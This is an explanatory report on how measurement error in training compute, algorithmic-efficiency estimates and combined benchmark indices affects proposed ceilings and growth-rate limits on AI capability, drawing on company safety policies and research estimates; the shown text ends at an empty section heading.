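# Measurement Error in Limits on the Level of AI Capability and Limits on Its Rate of Growth

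## Two kinds of limit and what each has to measure

Limits on AI progress are rules that would stop AI systems from becoming too capable, or improving too quickly, for safety research and law to keep up. A level-based limit, or ceiling, forbids any system above a stated amount of capability or compute (the arithmetic that computers perform to train and run a model). A rate-based limit caps how much capability or compute may grow in a given period, but not the level they may eventually reach.

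In 2026, people at the companies that build the strongest models supported both kinds of limit. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow down improving their models to give risk prevention time to catch up. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Two months after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a common stopping point for the industry.

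Under either kind of limit, someone has to measure the capability of a developer's newest model and compare the result with the limit. The measurement will be off by some amount, and whether that error matters depends a good deal on whether the rule limits the level of capability or its rate of growth.

### The two rules as formulas

Let x(t) stand for the capability of a developer's best system at date t, or for the logarithm of its effective compute, a quantity explained below. A ceiling requires

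x(t) ≤ L

and a rate limit requires

x(t) − x(t−1) ≤ r.

The ceiling L is a point on a capability scale, and the rate limit r is a distance along it. To enforce the ceiling, an official has to know where a system stands on the same scale as L. Enforcing the rate limit requires knowing only how far apart two readings are.

The simplest candidate for x is training compute, C, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually given in FLOP (floating-point operations). An inspector who knows which chips ran, and for how long, can estimate it. But C doesn't account for the new methods researchers keep finding that reach the same result with fewer operations. Algorithmic efficiency, A, is how much capability a developer gets per unit of compute compared with a reference date. Effective compute is E = C × A.

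Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how the company will manage catastrophic risks, gives the example of a developer that triples both its compute and its efficiency. The result is a ninefold "effective scaleup", equivalent to using nine times the compute with the old methods. Because these gains multiply, people who work with them take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum: log E = log C + log A, where E is the effective scaleup, C is the growth in compute and A is the growth in efficiency. A tenfold increase is one order of magnitude (OOM), so a ninefold increase is about 0.95 OOMs. Estimating A is much harder than counting C.

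Another way to measure capability is to test models. A capability index combines a model's results on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, into one score. The research group Epoch AI publishes a prominent one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). An index can reflect gains from any source, including those that don't show up in compute counts. But its units have no natural meaning, so a score of 150 is informative only when compared with other models' scores.

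### Bias and noise

Bias is an error that stays the same from one measurement to the next, while noise varies at random. A kitchen scale has a bias if it always shows 50 grams too much, and noise if it gives a slightly different weight each time for the same bag of flour.

Suppose a developer's true effective compute was 4×10^25 last year and is 3.6×10^26 now, the ninefold growth of Anthropic's example. Suppose also that the law sets a ceiling of 5×10^26, or alternatively a rate limit of tenfold growth a year. The developer complies with both. An inspector with imperfect instruments may conclude otherwise:

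| | Last year | This year | Growth | Ceiling of 5×10^26 | Limit of 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 4×10^25 | 3.6×10^26 | 9× | complies | complies |
| Bias: both readings twice too high | 8×10^25 | 7.2×10^26 | 9× | appears to violate | complies |
| Noise: first reading 20% low, second 25% high | 3.2×10^25 | 4.5×10^26 | 14× | complies | appears to violate |

The doubled readings do no harm to the rate limit, because the same factor sits in both years and drops out of the ratio. The random errors are much smaller, yet they defeat the rate limit while leaving the ceiling intact. In symbols, a reading y(t) on a logarithmic scale equals x(t) + b + e(t), with b for the bias and e(t) for the noise at that date. Subtracting last year's reading from this year's gives

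y(t) − y(t−1) = x(t) − x(t−1) + e(t) − e(t−1).

The bias has gone, and two lots of noise remain where a single reading has one.

### Ceilings on compute and on capability

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most concrete ceiling, a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks as an extinction threat. Under the treaty's example thresholds, the coalition would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, approve and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24, and allow smaller runs without approval. To verify compliance, it would locate existing AI chips, track new ones, and forbid anyone to gather more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips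 (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities.

A cap on training compute (C) does not cap effective compute (E), and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that AIs could keep improving through better algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency (A) tripled every year, effective compute would grow 27-fold in three years at a constant 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues propose restricting the research that produces such gains, with inspectors checking that medium-sized runs use only approved methods. The treaty would therefore limit C by counting it and try to hold A constant by law. Nobody would have to estimate A if the research restrictions worked, but if they failed, the compute cap would not show that A had risen.

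The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a different kind of ceiling in July 2026 in its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China place nearly all AI chips in data centres that both can audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, describes a capability ceiling that both countries then raise at the same rate and at the same time from the early 2030s. They stop raising it in the mid-2030s at "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which the AI Futures Project defines as AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Rodriguez and Cox report that the plan's authors give the plan, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

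Here L describes human performance, and someone would have to translate that description into a score an auditor can check. The rising stage of the plan limits growth as well as level, but it still needs an absolute measurement, because each country must show that its systems are below a line both have agreed on.

Pachocki's proposal of November 2026 uses a narrower quantity, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next fragment of a text. Developers usually track its logarithm, called the loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began to solve open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, in a passage quoted at length in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for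 training, but* (2026). Pachocki wants developers to commit to limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and to keep to them until they reach a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic, replied that each company computes its loss on its own private code, so the losses can't be compared across companies. He also pointed out that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have the same loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index, because the gap between them arose in training after the stage that the loss describes. A cap on C has a similar problem. It limits only what x measures, so developers can keep improving their models in ways that x leaves out. A rate limit on x would have the same weakness.

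### A limit on growth

In *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* (2023), Cleo Nardo proposed that humanity limit the growth rate of machine-learning training runs to less than 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year from 2020 until 2050. At that limit, training runs would grow 58 percent a year, doubling every 18 months and increasing a hundredfold each decade. When the post was written, they were growing by about 0.5 OOMs, or roughly threefold, a year. Nardo modeled the target on the 2°C target of the Paris climate agreement and offered no particular policy or justification, so that people with different reasons could support the same number.

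For the same reason, the statement is "intentionally ambiguous" about how to measure growth. Nardo suggested a measure, the "effective training footprint", but deliberately kept it out of the target. It counts every operation since the model's random starting state, including those that went into any earlier model the developer built upon. If a new method cuts the compute needed for a given score by some factor, the footprint of models that use the method rises by that factor, so the measure is essentially effective compute.

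An ambiguous target may work as a rallying point, but it could not be enforced. With the threefold yearly efficiency gain from Anthropic's example, a limit of 0.2 OOM is a mild brake if it applies to C alone, since a developer may raise its compute by 58 percent a year and its effective compute almost fivefold. If the limit applies to E, the developer has to cut its compute nearly in half every year. The difference between the two results depends entirely on the estimate of A.

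Readers of the post proposed another measure, an average of leading benchmarks similar to the basket of goods economists use to track inflation. The limit would cap the average's yearly percentage gain. One suggestion was to limit compute directly and use the benchmark average to adjust that limit. The reader who proposed the cap noted that it would give developers a reason to move into problem areas the benchmarks did not yet cover.

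Some recent proposals are called speed limits but don't measure growth. Amodei's principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) include speed limits against recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better AI models. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that in practice this means a waiting period. Anthropic will wait 14 days before a new frontier model may help to improve the next one, and Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for the law. The AI Futures Project has suggested a similar rule that would let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. An inspector can check compliance with such rules using dates and a record of which model did what. These rules avoid the problem of measuring growth, but they don't set how much capability may grow during the wait.

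### Thresholds that trigger on acceleration

AI companies have written rates of progress into their safety policies as triggers for safeguards rather than caps on growth. Anthropic's policy treats "double the rate of progress" in aggregate capabilities as a warning that AI has begun to automate AI research. Doubling here means making two years of ordinary progress in one year, so a baseline of 9× a year becomes 81×, which is twice the distance on a logarithmic scale. The threshold is met only if Anthropic also finds it plausible that automation accounts for much of the change. Crossing it commits the company to stronger security, comprehensive logging of its AI development and externally reviewed risk reports, but not to slowing down.

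OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its critical threshold at a "generational model improvement", such as the step from its model o1 to o3, "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", sustained for several months. A superhuman research agent would also meet the threshold. OpenAI's response is stricter than Anthropic's because OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. After that, the framework does not limit speed. A critic objected in *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* that OpenAI neither defines a generational improvement operationally nor gives a way to judge equivalence between releases.

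These triggers test whether the slope ratio, the recent rate of improvement divided by an earlier one, reaches 2 for Anthropic or 5 for OpenAI. A rate limit with r written into law needs two measurements. A slope ratio also needs a historical trend, and an error in that trend shifts every later result.

### The appeal of comparing a developer with itself

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to turn the company thresholds into one rule that outsiders could audit. Their threshold is progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months, and their main choice of measure is the ECI. They argue that imperfect benchmarks are acceptable because a benchmark "does not need to capture the level of AI capabilities", only the rate at which they change.

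This is the general intuition in favour of rate limits, and the subtraction above supports it. If an index misses some important skill, or an estimate of efficiency is too high by a constant factor, the mistake enters both readings and cancels. The same reasoning weakens Kaplan's objection about private test sets. Two companies that measure loss on different code cannot easily share a ceiling, but each could still report how far its own loss had fallen since last year. On this view, a regulator could start limiting growth before anyone has settled how to build an absolute scale. However, the argument depends on where the count starts and on whether the measure stays the same.

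Nardo's target shows what the starting point can do. It fixes the base at 1 January 2022, with a largest permitted footprint of 10^24 FLOP, and lets the limit rise from there:

log10 of the footprint ≤ 24 + 0.2 × (year − 2022).

A rate limit counted from a fixed base date is a ceiling that rises with time. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023 with an estimated 2.8×10^25 FLOP, was about 18 times over that year's limit of 1.58×10^24. Under the rule, it would have had to wait until March 2029. Nardo chose a past base date because, if the base were set on the day of negotiation, anyone who wanted a looser limit could get one by delaying the talks. A reader objected that few developers would agree to a rule that left them behind GPT-4's owner until 2029. Resetting the base each year to the latest measured value avoids that dispute and requires a shared scale only between neighbouring years,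 but it also leaves any excess growth from the previous year uncorrected.

Baselines also change when policies are redrafted. Anthropic's policy of March 2025 referred to acceleration in "effective scaling", and version 3.0, in February 2026, referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, according to the version history in Anthropic (2026). By July 2026, the policy compared progress with the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it had observed without such help. Anterola and colleagues insist that the trend be taken from a fixed period, because if the baseline rises along with steady acceleration, a break from the trend may never be detected, however large the total change.

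Drift in the yardstick changes the bias b, which cancels only if it is the same at both dates. Any change in b between them counts as growth. Anterola and colleagues expect evaluators to add new benchmarks as models improve, and warn that the choice of benchmarks may affect the results. Scores may also depend on the software that runs the test and on how much computing the model may use to answer. Even small changes in bias matter when the limit is as tight as 0.2 OOM. An efficiency estimate that drifts upwards by 26 percent a year uses up half of that limit even if the developer improves nothing, and one that drifts downwards by the same factor hides an equal amount of real growth.

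## Measuring effective compute

Effective compute is training compute (C) multiplied by algorithmic efficiency (A). A regulator can count C but must infer A, which researchers can estimate only by comparing models with one another. Published estimates of A's yearly growth range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold.

### Counting training compute

The European Union has official rules for counting training compute. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model matches the most advanced ones if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it, and the developer must then take on extra duties such as safety evaluations and incident reports. The European Commission (2025) explained how to count the compute in an annex to its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement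 on them. The Commission must adjust the threshold when technology changes, and it can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Either power can bring in a model whose capability comes from better methods rather than more compute.

Developers first pretrain a model to predict text from a very large collection, then adapt it in post-training. Post-training often uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts it towards attempts that score well. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, so the total includes both stages. It also includes the compute used to generate synthetic data (training material that a model produces), unless the data is public. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10,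 the compute for all 100 counts.

A developer may exclude from C its evaluations, failed experiments, and research from which its staff learned better training methods, so C omits most of the work of raising A. It may also exclude the separate reward models that score attempts in reinforcement learning, and the parent model in distillation, where a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one.

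Distillation can hide most of the compute behind a model. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the capabilities of its parent, BERT, with 3 percent of the compute. An auditor who followed the Commission's rule would record only the 3 percent, and an efficiency estimate based on that record would show a gain of more than thirtyfold. If developers always distilled to the same extent, the undercount would be a constant bias and would cancel out in comparisons between years, but it drifts when they rely more on distillation.

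The Commission offers two formulas for the count itself. A developer that knows its hardware can use

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H their peak speed in FLOP per second, and U the share of that peak they achieved. One language model in the annex took 370,000 hours of Nvidia H100 time. With a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 50 percent, that comes to about 6.5×10^23 FLOP. A developer that knows the model's design can use

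C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training run. Each token costs about two operations per parameter on its way through the model, and four more when the software works out how to correct the parameters. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens therefore took about 7.5×10^22 FLOP. The shortcut suits only dense models, which use all their parameters on every token.

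Developers may choose any method if they believe the true value is within 30 percent of the figure they report. The true value may therefore be up to about 0.15 OOMs below the reported figure or 0.11 above it. An error in the guessed utilisation could use up this whole margin. If the H100s in the example had reached 35 percent of their peak instead of 50, the true figure would be 30 percent below the estimate.

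Outsiders have less data. Some developers publish chip hours or token counts, which can be used directly in the formulas. When they don't, researchers may estimate compute from spending. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025 by converting spending figures from tax filings and Epoch AI's data into FLOP. The estimate relies on guesses about which chips OpenAI used, how heavily it used them and what they cost, though the researchers expected it to be roughly accurate. Their total includes experiments, which the Commission leaves out, so the two counts would differ even with perfect records.

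C does not always rise between generations. According to an analysis on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 is more capable, so in the equation E = C × A, A must have risen by a larger factor than E.

### Holding the score or the compute fixed

To estimate A, researchers need a measure of capability that lasts for years, but most benchmarks become too easy much sooner. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability number per model, using a method similar to the item response theory behind some school exams. On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year.

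The simplest way to estimate efficiency is to measure how the training compute needed to reach a fixed score falls over time. Ho and colleagues took a narrow band of capability, such as 0.8 to 1.1, and found the earliest model in it whose training compute they knew. They then picked out each later model in the band that had used less compute than any before it, and fitted a line through these models. The slope of the line gives the yearly reduction in compute. Across ten bands the median reduction was about tenfold a year, but the results ranged from 2× to 400×. The reduction was 300× a year in the band from 1.3 to 1.6 and 10× in the band from 1.4 to 1.7. Moving the band by a tenth of a unit thus changed the result thirtyfold, so the estimate depends heavily on which few models fall inside the band.

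Release dates can distort the slope as well. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, training efficiency would rise by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year.

The other direct method measures how much the score rises at fixed compute. Ho and colleagues grouped models whose training compute lay within a factor of √2 of a reference level, kept those that set a new best score, and again fitted a line. The median gain was about 0.4 units a year, in a range from 0.1 to 1.6. This quantity is more useful for assessing a cap on C, because it measures how much capability developers gain when their compute can't grow. But it is in capability units, and converting it to a multiplier requires knowing how much compute a unit is equivalent to.

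The same comparison is possible with a single pair of models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did five years earlier, and it does substantially better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI estimates in its newsletter that the efficiency gain behind that improvement was 2× to 5× a year.

### The fitted equation

Ho and colleagues trusted their direct estimates less than an equation they fitted to the same data. With x for capability and ln for the natural logarithm, it is

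x = k ln C + q.

Here k is the capability a developer gains by scaling up a given recipe (its algorithms and data), and q is the quality of the recipe. Suppose a model needs C₁ to reach some capability, and a year later another model needs only C₂. Setting the two equal gives

k ln C₁ + q₁ = k ln C₂ + q₂, and so C₁ / C₂ = e^((q₂ − q₁) / k).

The right-hand side is the yearly gain in efficiency. The equation can also be written x = k ln(C × e^(q/k)), which is the definition of effective compute with A = e^(q/k). Anyone who uses it assumes that capability depends only on E.

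To estimate k, Ho and colleagues needed models of different sizes that shared a recipe. They used three families of open models from Meta (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1), with four models in each, and found an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, q rose by 0.297 a year, so efficiency grew by e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold. Because k is the divisor in an exponent, modest differences in k change the result greatly. The k of 0.20 for LLaMA 2 implies a yearly gain of 4×, while the k of 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1 implies 20×. Including statistical uncertainty widens the range to between 1× and 50×. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it.

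Other choices also change the central estimate. Estimating k from all models with known compute, rather than only from families with a shared recipe, lowers the yearly gain to 2.7×. Estimating q from the models with the best recipes, rather than from the most capable ones, raises it to 9×. An ordinary regression of capability on compute and release date gives 20×. All of these numbers come from one dataset and one capability scale.

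### Why published estimates disagree

The lowest commonly quoted figures are close together. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three: Epoch AI's finding that the compute needed to reach a given performance halves about every 8 months (2.8× a year), Amodei's 2025 guess of about 4×, and an estimate of about 3× from the falling price of open models.

Whitfill and colleagues used a different method and got a similar estimate, with A growing about 3.5× a year. They used the time horizon, a measure by the evaluation group METR of the length, in human working time, of the software tasks that a model completes half the time. In their equations, growth in the time horizon equals a slope times the sum of the growth in C and the growth in A, all on logarithmic scales. The slope is how strongly the time horizon responds to compute. To check that it is stable, they compared models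 of different sizes within the LLaMA 3.1 family and within Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, since the algorithms are the same within each family.

Aaron Scher, who also led the draft treaty with the 10^24 FLOP cap, gives estimates at the high end. His *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (2025) uses the fixed-score method. His median is 16× a year and his overall guess is 20×, both well below the 60× in the title. Gundlach gives the smallest estimate, about 1.6× a year, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*.

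| Source | Year | Approach | Growth of A per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 2026 | Data and model size held fixed | 1.6× |
| Epoch AI's study of pretraining | 2024 | Statistical model | 3× (1.5× to 64×) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 2025 | Time horizons | 3.5× |
| Ho and colleagues | 2025 | Fitted equation | 6× (1× to 50×) |
| Ho and colleagues | 2025 | Fixed score | 10× (2× to 400×) |
| Epoch AI's newsletter | 2026 | Ho's judgement, all training compute | 10× (2× to 50×) |
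| *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* | 2025 | Fixed score | 20× (2× to 200×) |

The estimates disagree partly because they leave out different things. Epoch AI's 2024 study covered only pretraining. Later ones include some post-training gains, but companies publish so little about post-training compute that nobody has worked out a reliable trend. The omission is large. Ho's newsletter cites estimates of 5× to 30× for single post-training techniques and roughly 10× for early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Anthropic's figure for post-training, 3× a year, is an "informal estimate" with no published reasoning. Gundlach's 1.6× estimate holds the data fixed, and Ho suspects that better data accounts for most of the progress.

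Estimates of efficiency growth also depend on the level of capability, as the jump from 300× to 10× between neighbouring bands showed, and on the task. A developer can train towards a popular benchmark, and efficiency measured on that benchmark will then grow faster than efficiency at useful work. Ho thinks this calls for only slightly more scepticism about the fast estimates, though he admits he can't be precise.

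Some studies also assume that every developer has equally good software at any given date. Ho made this assumption in the 2024 study and now calls it clearly false. Whitfill has argued that it may bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. Scher would usually expect missing data on closed models to make the estimates too low.

Ho's best guess is 10× a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 50×, and he warns that his guess might change from one day to the next. The width of the interval matters more to a regulator than its centre. It runs from 0.3 to 1.7 OOMs, while the Commission's tolerance for C is about 0.15 OOMs at most. Counting chips more carefully would therefore do little to improve an auditor's estimate of E.

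### Whether one multiplier exists

All the estimates in the table assume that, at a given date, A is one number. In the fitted equation this means that a better recipe raises q and leaves k alone. If a new recipe also raises k, each doubling of compute buys more than it used to, and the gain depends on the size of the run. Write k₁ and q₁ for the old recipe, k₂ and q₂ for the new one. A run of size C with the new recipe then matches an old run that is larger by a factor of

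C^((k₂ − k₁) / k₁) × e^((q₂ − q₁) / k₁).

Only when k₁ and k₂ are equal does C drop out and leave a fixed multiplier.

Some experimental evidence suggests that C does not drop out. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in pretraining efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed key innovations from small training runs to see how much each contributed, and found that these innovations accounted for a gain of less than 10×. Other innovations in the literature added less than another 10×, which left most of the gain unexplained.

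Gundlach and colleagues then compared designs at increasing scale. The Transformer, which underlies today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16. They took 10^23 FLOP as the frontier of training compute, from a trendline through Epoch AI's list of notable models, although GPT-4's run was already more than 100 times larger. Extrapolating the comparison to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000×. If that is right, most of the measured progress came from scaling up just two innovations, the Transformer and a later correction to the ratio of training data to parameters. A would then partly measure C, and a developer that stopped adding compute would also lose some of its apparent efficiency gains.

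The extrapolation goes five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, so it only weakly supports any exact number. Ho also points out that capabilities improved in the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute, and he credits better data. But if efficiency gains depend even mildly on scale, an estimate from small open models may be wrong for the largest runs, which are the ones a limit is meant to restrict.

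Effective compute can also miss a jump in capability. According to Epoch AI, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer on some benchmarks. In Kaplan's example, the reasoning model o1 has the same loss as GPT-4o, so an auditor who inferred A from loss would have found no growth in effective compute between them, while one who used a test of hard science questions would have found a large gain. Reasoning models also gain capability by running for longer in use. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) treats this as a form of scaling separate from training compute that could weaken compute thresholds.

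The fixed-score method has the opposite weakness, because it may show progress when a developer has only copied an existing model with less compute. Ho describes a developer whose largest run so far used 10^25 FLOP. The developer can distill that model to get nearly the same capability with much less compute, but distillation won't give it a smarter model for another 10^25 FLOP. Scher's "catch-up" figures may therefore be right about how fast others can follow the leaders but much too high for the leaders' own effective compute. The 13-fold yearly drop in the price of AI that Epoch AI reported in September 2026 is not an estimate of A.

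### The old testing triggers

AI companies nevertheless built their first safety policies on effective compute. In September 2023, Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy required tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including in the middle of a training run. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December, required them after every twofold increase. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for every sixfold increase. These multiples set the interval between tests so that a model could not get far ahead of its last evaluation, but they did not limit growth.

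How often such a rule required new tests depended on the company's estimate of A. With constant training compute, a fourfold trigger would require new tests about every 15 months if A tripled each year, and about every 7 months if A grew tenfold each year. Because pretraining measures did not capture progress in post-training, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned to test after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

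The companies later relied less on the multiple. Anthropic's October 2024 revision kept the fourfold step, but only as one of two signs that a model had become notably more capable; the other was six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. OpenAI dropped its twofold rule in 2025 and tied testing to events, such as the release of a new frontier model or an update with an unexpectedly large gain in capability. OpenAI no longer needed to estimate A to know when to test, but it did need a way to tell how much more capable a model had become.

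## Measuring capability with a combined benchmark score

A developer that measures capability by testing its models doesn't have to estimate compute, but benchmarks tend to become too easy within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. Models released a few years apart may therefore have no useful test in common. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by linking benchmarks through models tested on more than one of them, using a method that Ho and colleagues adapted from item response theory.

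### From scores to capabilities

The method gives each model a capability, x, and each benchmark a difficulty, d, and a steepness, s. It assumes that scores follow an S-shaped (logistic) curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(x − d))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Much weaker models score close to 0 and much stronger ones close to 100, and the steepness determines how quickly scores climb in between. Rearranging the formula gives

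ln(score / (1 − score)) = s(x − d).

The left-hand side is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. Unlike the score, it rises by the same amount for each unit increase in x.

Suppose two models, P and Q, take an easy benchmark and a hard one, both with a steepness of 1:

| | Score on easy | Log-odds | Score on hard | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 73% | 1 | 27% | −1 |
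| Model Q | 95% | 3 | 73% | 1 |

P's log-odds are 2 lower on the hard benchmark than on the easy one, so the hard benchmark is 2 units harder. Q's log-odds are 2 higher than P's on both, so Q is 2 units more capable. If nobody had run Q on the easy benchmark, its result on the hard one would still be enough to place it on the same scale, because P's two results show how far apart the benchmarks are.

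The fit also estimates the steepness of each benchmark's curve. Epoch AI's data include two small versions of GPT-5 that took FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. One, with an ECI of 138.81, scored 8 percent, and the other, with an ECI of 141.96, scored 19 percent. Their log-odds differ by 0.99 over 3.15 points, which implies a steepness of about 0.31 per point and a difficulty of roughly 147 for FrontierMath. Two models are too few for a reliable estimate, so Epoch AI fits each curve to all the scores it has for that benchmark.

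Predicted scores never match actual scores perfectly, so the fitting software searches for the values that bring them closest. Item response theory usually works with right or wrong answers to individual questions, but Ho and colleagues used each benchmark's average score because many benchmarks don't release question-by-question results. Splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty therefore doubles its weight in the index.

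### Choosing the zero and the unit

Capability and difficulty enter the formula only as the difference x − d, so every predicted score stays the same if P, Q and both benchmarks move up by 100. The scores also stay the same if all capabilities and difficulties are multiplied by ten and the steepness is divided by ten. P and Q could therefore be at 1 and 3, or at 110 and 130 with the benchmarks at 100 and 120 and a steepness of 0.1. More test data would not show which scale to use, so the designers of an index have to set the zero and the unit by convention.

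Ho and colleagues fixed their scale by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, a commonsense reasoning test called WinoGrande, at 0 and its steepness at 1. Epoch AI fixed the ECI scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it may revisit both values. These models scored 1.81 and 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' original scale, so one unit on that scale equals about 24 ECI points. They measured growth of 0.55 units a year for the best models, or about 13 ECI points a year.

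Anthropic introduced its own version, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), in April 2026 in the system card (a technical report published with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal to Anthropic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is again set at 130. This anchor fixes the scale's offset but not the size of its unit, and Anthropic doesn't name a second anchor.

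Comparing scores between years cancels a mistake in the scale's zero point but not one in its unit. If test errors made the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 look 10 percent too small, setting that gap to 20 points would make every other distance on the scale 11 percent too long. A year's growth of 13 points would be measured as more than 14, and under a rate limit the difference would count against the developer.

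### The interval around a score

In September 2026, Anthropic published AECI scores for three recent models in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. The last column appears to show the number of benchmark results used for each score.

| Model | AECI | 95% interval | n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 161.98 | 158.20 to 169.00 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160.73 | 157.35 to 167.11 | 64 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 159.46 | 156.30 to 165.46 | 97 |

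Anthropic calculated the intervals by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80 percent of the benchmarks, and taking the range that held the middle 95 percent of results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has no interval because its score is defined as 130 in every refit. Any error in measuring that model affects the other models' scores.

The interval for Mythos 5.1 is almost 11 points wide, which is around ten months of progress at 13 points a year if AECI points are about the same size as Epoch AI's. Each model's interval also contains the other two models' scores. The error in the gaps between scores could still be much smaller than the separate intervals suggest, because leaving out a benchmark may push all three scores in the same direction. A rate limit would use these gaps, but Anthropic gives no interval for them.

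In another respect, the intervals are probably too narrow, because any two refits share most of their benchmarks. For a simple average, results from random 80 percent subsets vary only half as much as results from new sets of benchmarks of the full size. A fitted capability isn't a simple average, but the same effect should apply, and Anthropic mentions no correction for it. The published interval therefore indicates how much the score depends on particular benchmarks in Anthropic's collection, but understates how much it might change with a different collection. Anthropic names benchmark selection as its greatest uncertainty, and acknowledges that using the capability tests its staff regularly track is itself a selection.

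### Too few hard tests

Intervals widen at the frontier because a benchmark measures capability precisely only for models near its own difficulty. If a benchmark has a steepness of 0.1 per point and its scores are uncertain by 2 percentage points either way, the capability estimate for a model that scores 50 percent is off by at most 0.8 points in each direction. A model that scores 97 percent could have a true score anywhere from 95 to 99 percent, so its capability could be 5 points lower or 11 points higher than estimated.

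The interval for Mythos 5.1 is lopsided in the same way, with 3.8 points below the estimate and 7.0 above. Anthropic found that most of its benchmarks were below Mythos Preview's level and few were near it. Mythos Preview solved every hacking challenge Anthropic gave it from Cybench in all ten attempts. A perfect score shows that a model is well above the benchmark's difficulty, but not how far above.

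Test designers face a trade-off between precision and range. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a benchmark of 1,000 questions. If all the questions are about equally hard, the benchmark measures precisely, but only within a narrow range of capability. If their difficulty varies widely, it covers a wide range but has few questions at any one level, so the results are noisy.

Errors at the two ends of the curve can also distort measured growth. Some benchmarks have errors in their answer keys. If 5 percent of the answers are wrong, a flawless model will score 95 percent, and measured capability will stop rising however much models improve. Most models score near zero on new and very hard benchmarks, so Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are.

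### Old scores that move

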